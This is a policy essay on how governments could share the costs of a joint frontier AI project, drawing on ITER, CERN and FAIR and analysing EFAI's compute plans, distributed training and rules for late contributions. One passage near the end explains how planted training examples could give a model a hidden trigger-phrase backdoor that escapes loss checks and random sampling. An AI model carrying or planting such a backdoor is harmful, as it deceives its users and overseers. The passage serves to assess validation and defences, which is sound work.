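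The cases provide little evidence on whether fines would work between governments, because hardly anyone has fined a member for delivering parts late. They also do not show that in-kind payment makes a project more expensive overall. In-kind payment adds negotiations, duplicate tooling and repairs, but nobody knows what the same machines would have cost with a single buyer.

### The case for paying in parts

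Supporters of in-kind payment can reply that, if asked to pay in cash, governments might have contributed less or not joined at all. Slides from a workshop at ESS (2022) describe high returns to national industry as a way to "politically justify" a country's participation in big science projects.

In-kind contributions from the 11 non-host members of ESS were to cover about 37% of construction, or roughly €680 million of the original cost limit. That is more than the €550 million in additional costs that came later. In-kind payment did not cause all of those costs, but even if it had, ESS would have had less money without these contributions if the governments had refused to give cash instead.

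At least some of the governments would probably have agreed to pay in cash. The same governments agreed to pay about 30% of their share of ESS that way, and CERN's members pay cash every year. But CERN's members have had decades to get used to its rules, whereas a new project has to persuade finance ministries before it has achieved anything. In-kind payment may help most at that stage, but cause the most trouble later, when the parts have to fit together.

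In 2025 FAIR and Poland compromised on two components of the main ring, called feedboxes, that Poland might otherwise have supplied in kind. FAIR will buy them on the open market. If a Polish company wins the contract, Poland can ask for the order to count as its contribution. Polish companies can still win the work, but FAIR can choose another supplier if its offer is better.

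## What would countries contribute to a joint AI project?

Governments training an AI model together would mostly contribute computing time, along with data, staff and money. All of these have other uses, unlike the feedboxes that FAIR needed built for its own accelerator. A government can therefore offer them without first setting up a production line, but it often has to take them away from somebody who is already using them.

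### What a frontier model takes

A frontier model is one of the best that anyone has built. Its developers collect and clean an enormous amount of text and other data. In a training run, thousands of chips process the data for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside the model (its weights) so that it predicts the data better. The developers then train the model further on practice tasks and on examples that experts have written or graded. Abecassis and colleagues note that staying at the frontier takes several training runs per generation of models, as well as experiments, some of which fail.

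| Input | What a state could give in kind | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Time on a public supercomputer, or a new cluster | Other researchers already use the machines, and new chips come from American companies |
| Power and sites | Land, permits, a grid connection, electricity | Electricity is expensive in much of Europe |
| Data | Public archives and records, labelling by experts | Privacy and ownership |
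| Staff | Researchers and engineers on loan from public laboratories | Many of the people with the right experience work for companies |
| Money | Nothing, since this is the cash share | Governments have to find it in their budgets |

For countries other than the United States and China, computing power in practice means American chips, according to Abecassis and colleagues. This removes one of the main attractions of contributing in kind, since much of what a European government spent on a new AI cluster would leave the continent. Time on an existing supercomputer is easier to give because the government has already paid for the machine. It would still have to pay for the electricity, and those hours would no longer be available for other people's research.

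Electricity is a weak point for Europe. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, cites a European Commission report that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. But governments control some things that companies cannot buy. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research group Forethought, suggests that governments could commission power stations, waive environmental restrictions or solve zoning problems for data centres. A building permit might save a project a year, but it is unclear what credit value the partners would give it.

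Most training data is already on the public internet. The expensive part is the examples that experts label and annotate, which companies usually pay for and keep to themselves. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that countries share this cost and add datasets that their governments and industries own.

They are also optimistic about staff. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, they count 87 who come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. However, this count includes a French researcher who has spent a whole career in California. A government can lend a project staff from its own laboratories, but it would have to recruit researchers who work for companies such as Google.

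The cost of training leading AI models is growing quickly. Abecassis and colleagues start from an estimated $480 million for the leading training run of 2025, xAI's Grok-4, and multiply it by 2.4 each year, the average growth rate from 2016 to 2024. This gives $1.1 billion for 2026 and $6.6 billion for 2028, excluding staff. By a similar method, the hardware for the leading cluster rises from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At 2.4-fold annual growth, it would cost about $38 billion in 2030, less than a twenty-fifth as much. Countries planning a joint project therefore can't be sure of even the order of magnitude of its cost.

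### Four proposals for sharing the work

The *Blueprint* by Abecassis and colleagues is for what they call "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI resources but too few to stay at the frontier alone. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff in agreed amounts, and their licensing rights and access to the models could depend on how much they gave. The work would take place at a few core facilities, fewer than there are members, so that researchers and chips are not spread too thinly.

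Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN's proportional contributions as a model for scaling each country's access to its contribution. The space station is a closer precedent than CERN's cash dues, because its partners earned research time by supplying hardware. The *Blueprint* leaves the project's founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. If they chose open release, access could not depend on contributions, since even a country that had contributed nothing could download the weights and run the model.

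*An Airbus for AI*, which the Public AI Network published in 2025, proposes a public-private laboratory. It includes a table comparing three ways for a country to get frontier AI: buying access to closed models, adopting open ones and backing a national company. The *Blueprint* adapts this table and adds a multinational partnership as a fourth option, the only one it rates well on competitiveness, sovereignty and cost. The *Blueprint* also argues for such a partnership, which may have influenced its ratings.

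Under Forethought's proposal, by contrast, members would mainly invest money in return for equity, which would also determine votes. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, an organisation through which governments jointly owned communications satellites.

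| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other founders: Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom | 15% together |
| Countries in good standing, which agree not to train frontier models themselves | 10% together |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy in | 23% |

The eight smaller founders would hold less than 2% each on average. With 52%, the United States could make most decisions alone, although major ones would need the support of two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. Forethought defends the American majority on grounds of feasibility, arguing that the United States would not join a project it did not largely control and would probably dominate AI if there were no joint project.

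The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI, so no member would have to build a particular piece of the model. Some founders would still contribute something other than money. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are among the proposed founders because chip production depends on them, and they could promise the project priority for chips or for the machines that make them. Half the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

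The AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions, is exploring another approach in Project Tapestry (2026), which would distribute the development itself among the participants. One technique is federated learning, in which each computing centre trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back the changes to the model instead of the data. A coordinator combines the changes and sends out a new version for the next round of training. A hospital system or national archive could then help train the model on data it is not allowed to export. Abecassis and colleagues point to work on this technique by GENCI, the French agency for supercomputing, and the University of Bristol, but they expect computing power in one place to perform somewhat better than the same amount spread over several.

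### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in December 2026. The Élysée, the French president's office, announced it in *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) as a non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power and engineering for universities. It is to practise open science and explore approaches beyond large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots.

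MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* describes plans for a "European Frontier AI initiative", apparently the same project under an earlier name. Its early priorities were reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), AI agents, AI for physical machines, and world models, which predict how an environment will change. Piotr Sankowski, who heads Poland's IDEAS Research Institute, sits on EFAI's advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

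EFAI's private partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl, and the American chip company AMD. The participating countries are "planning to support" the laboratory with 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers for five years (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). The Élysée puts funding for the first phase at more than €1 billion, so more than €200 million has to come on top of the €800 million.

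The private money has been committed, but the public computing time is still just planned. Paperjam's *IA*, a report from Luxembourg, notes that the countries have yet to decide exactly what each will contribute. If they split the hours equally, each would provide about 14.3 million a year, the output of some 1,600 chips. Luxembourg would have good reason to object to providing as much as Germany. A scale based on national income, like CERN's, would avoid that, but income is only a rough guide to how many chips a country's public laboratories have.

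The public hours could easily be worth more than the private money. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, they would be worth €200 million a year, or €1 billion over the five years. At any price above €1.60, they would be worth more than €800 million over the same period. If €2 is about right, the public hours are the largest contribution to EFAI, and nobody has yet divided them up.

EFAI also needs a legal form, and its founders plan to use a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which lets EU countries run digital projects together. The Commission has promised to speed up the approvals. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the laboratory's expected start date. That leaves at most seven months from the launch to agree on the shares.

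Open science makes that negotiation harder in one respect. If EFAI publishes its results, a country will be able to use them whether it contributed a million hours of computing time or none, so it has a reason to leave the contributing to others. The *Blueprint*'s members could restrict access to their models, but EFAI's founders would have to rely more on other benefits to attract contributions. The announcement emphasises keeping talent in Europe and creating start-ups. Those benefits probably depend largely on where the researchers work, so countries can bargain over location as well as computing time.

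### How much is 100 million GPU-hours?

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours would take about 11,400 chips running continuously for a year. If the chips were available only 85% of the time, EFAI would need about 13,400.

Europe has granted computing time before, but in smaller amounts than EFAI plans. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025), a project building open language models for Europe, announced a grant of over 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, Jupiter in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. It was the first AI project to receive strategic access to several centres of EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its partners fund supercomputers. EFAI's plan amounts to ten such grants every year for its first five years, and Spain, which hosts one of the four machines, is not among its founders.

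On 13 February 2026, the Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition that offered another such grant to a single project to train a frontier model (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* gives the prize as up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing resources for one year. A company had to lead each bid, and the winner's model must have open weights. In both cases a funding body awarded computing time to a project once, whereas under EFAI governments would have to keep supplying it for five years, through elections and budget rounds.

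The next table compares EFAI's plan with other computing resources. The annual figures assume that every chip runs all year.

| Resource | Number of chips | GPU-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM's grant, if spent in one year | 1,140 | 10 |
| EFAI's planned public computing time, per year | 11,400 | 100 |
| Jupiter, Germany's largest public supercomputer | 24,000 | 210 |
| One of the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" | 100,000 | 876 |
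| American AI clusters, October 2025 | 1,079,000 | 9,450 |

The figure for American clusters comes from the *Blueprint*, which takes it from the research group Epoch AI's database and converts it into Nvidia H100 equivalents. The other rows count different kinds of chips, so the comparison is rough. Differences between chips also matter for EFAI, because an hour on a new chip can be worth several on one from an older supercomputer, and a government that wanted to meet its quota cheaply would offer the older machine.

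EFAI's plan is large by European standards. It would use nearly half of the Jupiter supercomputer, or a smaller share of several machines that other scientists use for climate models and physics. Those scientists will probably object, and their governments will have to choose between them and EFAI every year.

EFAI's average number of chips is small by the standards of the leading companies. If we assume that a chip costs $40,000, including its share of servers and networking, the $5.7 billion cluster that Abecassis and colleagues projected for 2026 would have about 140,000 chips, twelve times EFAI's average. The largest clusters now in use may be even larger. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run of 2026 would cost $1.1 billion, while Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs of $5–10 billion by then.

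An annual total also doesn't show how many chips are available at once. To use all 100 million hours in a single 90-day run, EFAI would need about 46,000 chips working together, almost twice as many as Jupiter has. Until the gigafactories open, EFAI will more likely use its hours for many experiments and medium-sized runs, which would suit a research laboratory better than a competitor to OpenAI.

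### Too small and too slow?

Sceptics can point to EFAI's small size, among other things. At the price assumed above, its cash and computing time together come to roughly €2 billion over five years. Per year, that is about 4% of what the Centre for Future Generations expects a "CERN for AI" to cost.

Public computing projects also tend to run late. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues were counting on five gigafactories, with at least 100,000 chips each, by 2027. The Commission did not invite bids until 30 July 2026. By then the plan had grown to seven gigafactories. McNeil reports that the Commission is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026) objects in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion of the total is committed and that the chips will still be American.

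A slow start is especially damaging because the most advanced AI keeps improving. If spending on the leading training run keeps growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, it will be 33 times as high in EFAI's fifth year as in its first, while EFAI's allocation stays at 100 million hours. Better chips would make each hour more productive, but only if the member states bought them.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that bridge powers do not have to match American or Chinese spending. They cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, whose models came fairly close to the best for less money through better design. McNeil writes that Mistral has not kept pace with American companies or with DeepSeek, so it is now a less encouraging example. Abecassis and colleagues also argue more broadly that a public project can have aims other than winning the commercial race. It might aim to build models that a government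 can trust with sensitive work, or to provide access that no foreign supplier can cut off. It could also try a new method that needs less computing power.

This reply works better for EFAI than for the *Blueprint*. EFAI's founders have promised open research on long-term problems, and a laboratory with 11,400 chips can do much of that. In the *Blueprint*, however, Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership can produce frontier models, and that only frontier-level abilities would end its members' dependence on other countries' AI. By their own argument, a partnership that stayed well behind the frontier would still train people and build useful datasets but would not achieve its main purpose.

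Using the open models that companies already release would be cheaper than a joint project. The *Blueprint* puts them about three months behind the best closed models in one passage and more than six months behind in another. Its objection to relying on them is mainly about the future, because licences can forbid military use and governments may block the release of models they consider dangerous. A country that worries about this may want to pay for a joint project even if it expects the result to be worse than the models it can download today. But it will probably value the project as insurance, and governments find it easier to postpone paying for insurance than for a machine that their own factories are building.

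## What would a late or missing contribution do to a training run?

If a government postpones its contribution, the harm to its partners depends on whether computing power is more like money or a machine part. A project that receives a seventh less money can still do most of what it planned, but ITER's reactor cannot run if any of its nine vessel sectors is missing.

Suppose seven countries each provide a site with the same number of identical chips for a 100-day training run. The run needs 700 site-days of computation, and one site drops out before the run starts. The other six countries have three options.

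| Response | Length of the run | Computation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run for longer | 117 days | As planned | About 17 extra days at each of six sites |
| Train on less | 100 days | 14% less | A slightly worse model |
| Rent the difference | 100 days | As planned | The price of 100 site-days |

A site that fails partway through delays the run less. If it failed after 50 days, the run would still need 350 site-days, which the remaining six sites could supply in 58 days, so the run would end on day 108.

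To see how much worse the model would be with less training, consider its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Some loss is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. The rest, the reducible loss, tends to fall by a steady percentage each time computation doubles. Assume for illustration that

reducible loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the amount of computation. With six-sevenths of the planned computation, the reducible loss is (6/7)^(−0.05) ≈ 1.008 times as high, an increase of about 0.8%.

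An experiment at Google gives a rough check of the formula. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) gave a small model about 12.5% more computation than planned, and its total loss fell by about 0.2%. The formula predicts a 0.6% fall in the reducible part of the loss, which would match the result if that part were a third of the total loss. The model's average scores on language and image tests barely changed.

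A partnership could also rent the missing computing power. If EFAI's seven members split their planned computing time equally, replacing one member's share for a year would cost about €29 million at the €2 an hour assumed earlier. But large blocks of the newest chips are scarce. Anthropic alone pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a cluster, according to *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay on what allied countries would need to build a frontier model. Abecassis and colleagues accept renting as a way to start but warn that it makes a partnership more vulnerable over time.

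In this example, contributions add up, as money does, so the result depends on their total rather than on the weakest one. But the project cannot save computing time as it can save money. If a site stands idle in March, the project cannot use those hours in June.

### Waiting for the slowest site

The example assumes that six sites can carry on without the seventh. In ordinary synchronous training they cannot, at least not without interruption, because the sites repeat the same cycle many thousands of times:

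1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site processes its own batch of data and calculates how the model's weights should change.
3. The sites exchange these proposed changes and average them.
4. Every site applies the average, so the copies are identical again, and the next cycle begins.

No site can finish the third step until the last set of changes arrives. Suppose six sites need 20 seconds for a cycle and the seventh needs 24. All seven then take 24 seconds per cycle and together process 17.5 batches a minute. Without the slow site, the other six would process 18. Including the seventh site therefore reduces the total if its cycle takes over a sixth longer than the others'.

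Breakdowns cause more waiting, and they become more frequent as a run grows. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports that a synchronous run at Meta did useful work 95–97% of the time with about 32,000 chips. With 100,000, the paper predicts a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 minutes in every 18, or 44%, for training.

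They divided the chips into groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue. In a test with 98,000 chips, this cut the stoppage from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of useful time to 80%. Smaller tests with 256 chips found no significant harm to the model.

A joint project could treat each country's site as one such group. But Meta's groups were in nearby buildings with a fast network between them, and they still exchanged changes in every cycle. Connections between sites in Finland and Italy would be much longer and probably slower.

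### Training without waiting

Groups of chips with slow connections between them can exchange changes less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues let each group train alone for many cycles before sharing the total change in its weights. Eight groups trained this way did as well as fully synchronous training while communicating 500 times less, but they still had to wait for one another at each exchange.

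Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version, removes most of that wait. A central computer collects changes from whichever groups are ready and waits briefly for the rest. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and none to missing groups. A group that returns after a long failure copies the current model from another group and rejoins.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated training on 1.2 million chips, each of which failed once a year on average. The chips did useful work 88% of the time when split into eight independent groups, compared with 58% under conventional training, even when conventional training could continue with fewer chips after a failure. A model with 5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) averaged 69.8 on language tests after training through the simulated failures, compared with 70.1 for a conventionally trained model that had no failures.

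The method also works with a mixture of chips, which matters if some countries offer older supercomputers. In one test, the slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest even before the researchers added further variation. Waiting for every group reduced useful time to 84%, while the grace period kept it at 100% and produced a model that was about as good. With no grace period, the model's average score on image tests fell from about 37 to 26, so some waiting is worthwhile.

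In another test, closer to the seven-site example, the researchers doubled the number of groups for half of the computation. The run took 25% less time, as expected if twice as many groups work twice as fast. In conventional training, the same extra chips made the run 2% longer, because bringing them in and exchanging data took more time than the extra chips saved. Whether adding chips shortens a run therefore depends partly on the training method.

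Training this way needs little bandwidth between data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a summary of the research, gives a simulated requirement of 0.84 gigabits per second for eight data centres, compared with 198 for conventional training. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over connections of 2–5 gigabits per second. The run was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over such links, but the researchers call the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a large project would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

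All of these groups belonged to one company, and the largest model in the quality comparisons had only 9 billion parameters. Scores fell slightly with 16 groups instead of 8. The tests didn't measure how much quality a frontier model would lose.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run with many owners. At least 70 participants helped to train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, and they could join or leave at any time. Each was expected to have at least eight modern chips. The organisers used contributions from up to 20 participants at once, but the average was 16.9, about 15% below the maximum. That is close to losing one site in seven, and the organisers responded by training for longer. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing and the rest mainly exchanging results.

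The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the new model was far from the frontier. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that earlier internet-trained models used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier models. *Import AI 439* (Clark, 2026) reports that the computation used in such projects has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with just over fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the gap would take about five years to close.

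Governments would not have to start from that level, because they could connect a few large sites instead of many small ones. Companies have already trained several frontier models in more than one data centre, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). A joint run could continue after losing a site if the project had chosen a suitable method and tested it beforehand.

### What a year's delay costs

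The computation used in frontier training runs is growing fivefold a year, so a 14% cut equals about five weeks of growth. In the seven-site example, running for 17 extra days would therefore set the project back less than finishing on time with less training.

A year's delay is much more serious. A site that could have supplied 10% of the computation in a leading run could supply only 2% a year later, because the leading run would by then use five times as much computation.

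The EU's gigafactories are a realistic example of a delay. They were originally due in 2027, but bidding opened only in July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so even a very fast builder would probably not finish until 2028. At $40,000 each, a gigafactory's 100,000 chips would cost about $4 billion. That is 37% of the $10.8 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading cluster of 2027, but only 19% of the $20.6 billion for 2028. A year's delay would therefore roughly halve the site's relative size by cost, and the loss in relative computation could be greater.

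ITER's parts age much more slowly than computing hardware. A vessel sector that arrives two years late can still do the same job, but it may delay everyone else. A late computing site causes less delay if the other sites can train without it, but it loses much of its value.

The difference would give a country another reason to delay its contribution, even if it had the money and fully intended to pay. If computation in frontier runs grows fivefold a year while their cost grows 2.4-fold, a dollar buys about twice as much computation as it did the year before. A country that owed a fixed amount of computation might therefore save up to half the cost by buying its chips a year late. This estimate is rough because the two growth rates come from different sources.

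A research laboratory such as EFAI does not have to match the leading companies, so it would mainly lose a year of experiments and any staff who left because they lacked the computing power to run them. If the late site had newer chips, the remaining researchers might be able to do more with it than first planned.

### Faults that are hard to see

A site delivered on time can still damage the run, because some chips occasionally produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. During Meta's run on 32,000 chips, these faults caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total. Salpekar and colleagues traced them to just seven servers, but the investigations took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped to enormous values.

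To find such servers, Meta's engineers made them repeat the same training calculation under settings that should always give identical results, so any difference revealed a fault. A joint project could run this check before it accepts a site, but a chip that makes a mistake once a month would probably pass. The project would also have to repeat the test during the run, which takes chips away from training and requires access to another government's machines. Meta owned all its servers, so it could remove a bad one without asking anybody.

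Acceptance tests work best for what a site does all the time. The project can count the chips and measure their speed, memory and network connections, or train a small model whose result it already knows. It should also test the sites together, since CERN's magnets passed individual tests in 2007 but failed after workers connected them.

A project can check contributions as they come in. In the Covenant run, a program called a validator tested some of the participants' proposed changes on small samples of data to see whether they reduced the model's loss. It also compared how much each change it tested improved the model on the data it had assigned to that participant and on other data. If the model improved more on the other data, the participant might have copied someone else's work, and the validator gave a negative score. On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes at a time, and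 the run used changes from 16.9 of them. Some of the difference was deliberate, because the organisers wanted replacements ready.

This kind of check is better at finding useless work than harmful data. Suppose someone plants examples that teach a model to misbehave when it sees a rare phrase. The model might still get better at predicting ordinary text, so its loss would fall as usual. Inspectors would be unlikely to find the examples by sampling. If one document in a million is corrupt, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one.

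Duplicated data is easier to deal with. Two national archives may both offer the same newspapers, and a project that credited them by the number of words would credit the same text twice. Software can find exact copies, but translations and reworded versions are harder to spot. If the project notices the overlap only after training, it can't recover the computing time it used on the copies.

With the methods described above, every site holds a complete copy of the model's weights, so a thief needs to break into only the least secure one. Each new partner therefore adds computing power but also increases the risk of theft. If each of seven sites had an independent 2% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 13%.

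*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company met even the third level, at which a developer can probably stop criminal groups and insiders. Public research centres, which many outside scientists use, may find that level even harder to reach. Inspectors can check locks, software and staff procedures and pay experts to attempt a break-in, but a failed attempt does not prove that a foreign intelligence service would also fail. Theft would matter less to EFAI if it published its models.

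### What the partners could not easily replace

The seven-site example is much less reassuring if one event affects every site. Advanced chips are the most obvious risk, because the United States can restrict their export. A partner with the money, the building and the political will might still be unable to deliver because a government outside the project had blocked its chips. Fining that partner would achieve nothing, and the same decision might have cut off the other partners' chips too.

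In June 2026 the United States hurt its allies by using such controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, for domestic cybersecurity reasons. Leicht argues that a government willing to do this might also stop chips from reaching a project that set out to match American AI. The project Leicht imagines would need about 3 million chips over four years, at a cost of $275–300 billion including data centres, though Leicht warns that these numbers could be far off.

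Under a ban on new chip exports, the partners could finish the current run on the chips already at the site, but they would struggle to expand or replace broken equipment. If the compute used in frontier training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would soon be far behind. Renting compute probably wouldn't solve this, since American companies own much of the capacity.

Leicht sees two reasons why the chips might keep coming. Nvidia, the main supplier, wants more customers and has influence in Washington. The partners could also threaten to withhold things that American chip production needs, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. Leicht calls this "a highly risky bet", and it would work only if the partners stayed united. The United States could offer one of them data centres and an exemption from the controls in return for leaving. The project would then lose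 that country's contribution and perhaps some bargaining power.

Belfield proposes using the same dependence to hold an international agreement together. Only countries with approved rules for frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. The threat of being cut off is credible because many of the steps in making these chips depend on only one to three companies. The arrangement would suit a project led by the United States, but a project that wanted independence from the United States would face that threat itself.

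Power connections are also slow to replace. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* quotes the head of a large American utility as saying that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". The paper suggests building smaller data centres where the grid has spare capacity and training across them. Leicht's project would need 5–6 gigawatts, or 0.7–0.9 gigawatts at each of seven equal sites. Splitting the run makes a single failed connection less damaging, but the partners would still need to find power elsewhere for the affected chips.

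Leading researchers are hard to replace for a different reason: extra computing power does not make up for their absence. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite plenty of chips and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. Leicht's project would have about seven founders and 150 senior researchers, whom it would have to pay $5–8 million a year each. A government that had promised a researcher with experience of frontier training could send three people without that experience and claim to have contributed more staff time than it owed.

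Researchers also depend increasingly on AI agents, and the best agents belong to companies the project would compete with. According to Leicht, Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models. If other companies did the same, the project's researchers would work more slowly even with every promised chip delivered, because a new project would have no comparable agents of its own at first.

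## What rules would protect a joint AI project from shortfalls?

Partners in a joint AI project should agree, before anyone is late, on what will happen if one of them fails to supply the computing time, data or money it promised. If they wait, a late member may be able to veto new penalties, as at ITER. No agreement between partners can stop a foreign government from blocking their chips or a foreign company from restricting its AI agents.

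The table lists seven possible rules. Most of them adapt something that ITER, CERN or the space station already does.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash core | Nobody has money to fix a problem | Each member pays part of its share into a central fund | Governments prefer to spend at home |
| Credit only after tests | A contribution does not work | The project counts only what has passed its tests | Some faults appear later |
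| Credit that falls with delay | A member saves money by waiting | A late contribution counts for less each month | Members will dispute who caused the delay |
| Deposits | A contribution never comes | The project holds enough money to buy a replacement | They tie up a lot of money |
| Spare capacity | A site fails during a training run | Members promise more than the project needs | A chip ban would affect the spare sites too |
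| Automatic step-in | Members negotiate while the project waits | After a fixed period, the project arranges a replacement without a vote | There may be no replacement |
| Votes and model access tied to delivery | A member benefits without contributing | Its rights depend on what it has supplied | The project cannot take back a model that a member has copied |

### Giving credit for computing time

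To stop members from filling their quotas with old chips, the project could run the same short training job on each member's machines and give credit for work completed instead of hours. If an old chip took four times as long as a new one, its owner would have to run it for four hours to earn the credit a new chip earns in one. The project could repeat the test every month, so that a member earned nothing just for opening a site.

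Tests will miss some faults, as they did with ITER's thermal shields. The project could therefore hold back a tenth of each site's credit until the training run ends, and cancel that tenth if engineers trace corrupted results to the site. This would work less well for data, because engineers may never find out which archive caused a model's bad behavior.

To discourage delay, the project could also reduce credit by a formula. As an illustration, suppose credit halves every 12 months:

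credit = V × 2^(−t/12)

Here V is the full value of the contribution and t is the delay in months. A contribution six months late is credited at 71% of its value, and one that is two years late at 25%. A member that owed 14.3 million GPU-hours and supplied them all six months late would get credit for 10.1 million. To earn full credit at that point, it would have to supply 20.2 million.

The 12-month halving period roughly matches how quickly computing gets cheaper. If waiting a year halves the price of computation but doubles the amount a country must supply, the country saves nothing by waiting. However, the formula does not compensate the other members for the delay. If credit halved every nine months instead, a contribution a year late would earn only 40% of its full credit, and the late member would lose money.

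The rule would be unfair if the central organisation had caused the delay, as ITER's sometimes did by changing designs. An independent engineer could decide within 30 days whether to stop counting the delay against the member. The member would have to accept the decision at first but could appeal later.

### How large should a deposit be?

Suppose that seven equal members owe a project 100 million GPU-hours a year, the amount that EFAI plans to use, and one of them supplies nothing. The project is then short of 14.3 million hours. If renting costs $3 an hour, the replacement costs

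14.3 million × $3 ≈ $43 million

Each member would therefore deposit $43 million to cover one year. The price is an assumption. At $2 an hour the deposit would be $29 million, and at $5 it would be $71 million. The project should reset the deposit each year using the prices cloud companies offer it.

The other members can use such a deposit to rent whatever a member fails to supply, without having to punish anyone or prove bad faith. A member might choose to forfeit its deposit if running its own supercomputer costs more than renting one, and the project would still get its computing hours. But the member has to pay the deposit into the project's account beforehand, because a government that defaults may have no money.

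Seven deposits would tie up $300 million, so members might prefer a shared fund. If each member independently had a 10% chance of defaulting in a given year, the chance of three or more defaults would be less than 3%. A fund covering two defaults would need $86 million, or about $12 million from each member. However, a defaulter would then lose only $12 million by withholding hours worth $43 million, unless it also had to refill the fund. A chip shortage would be a bigger problem for the fund, because it could make several members default just as rental prices rose.

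Spare capacity covers a shortfall faster than renting does. If each of the seven members promised 16.7 million hours instead of 14.3 million, a sixth more, one could deliver nothing and the project would still have its 100 million. If every member delivers, researchers can use the extra hours for experiments, whereas a spare section of ITER's vacuum vessel would have no other use.

A deposit is of little use if the members have to vote on spending it. Under an automatic step-in rule, the director could rent replacement capacity once a member was, say, 30 days late, and charge it to that member's deposit. The project would need a standing contract with a cloud company so that it did not have to look for chips after the default. The project could not rent a substitute for a building permit or a national archive, which only one government can provide, so it should not make a training run depend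 on these until it has them.

### Can the project withhold the model?

Abecassis and colleagues suggest scaling members' access to the models according to their contributions. Whether this would deter members from defaulting depends on where the models run.

If a model runs only on the project's own computers, the project can cut off a defaulter within minutes. But by then the defaulting government may be using the model in hospitals or tax offices. One of the *Blueprint*'s main objections to American AI is that the supplier could cut off access in this way. A member that took the threat seriously would keep a second supplier, which would weaken the threat. The other members would be more likely to impose a milder penalty, such as raising the defaulter's price or limiting its use of the model.

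If the project gives each member a copy of the weights, it cannot reliably get a copy back from a member that defaults. It can withhold later versions, so that member's copy will gradually become outdated. Know-how is even harder to recover. Abecassis and colleagues note that AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets instead of patents, and researchers who return home will remember how the project trained its model.

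Splitting a training run across members' sites makes this problem worse, because each site usually has its own copy of the weights. A member that left near the end of the run would have a nearly finished model. The project could keep the weights at a few central sites and use the others for cleaning data and small experiments, but then it could not use all of its chips for the main run.

The threat to withhold the model is also only as strong as the model's advantage over the alternatives. If free models are three to six months behind the best closed ones, a member that loses access to a frontier model can have something similar within months. If the joint model is behind the best closed ones, the member may lose nothing. The project has no model to withhold in its first years, when it most needs contributions.

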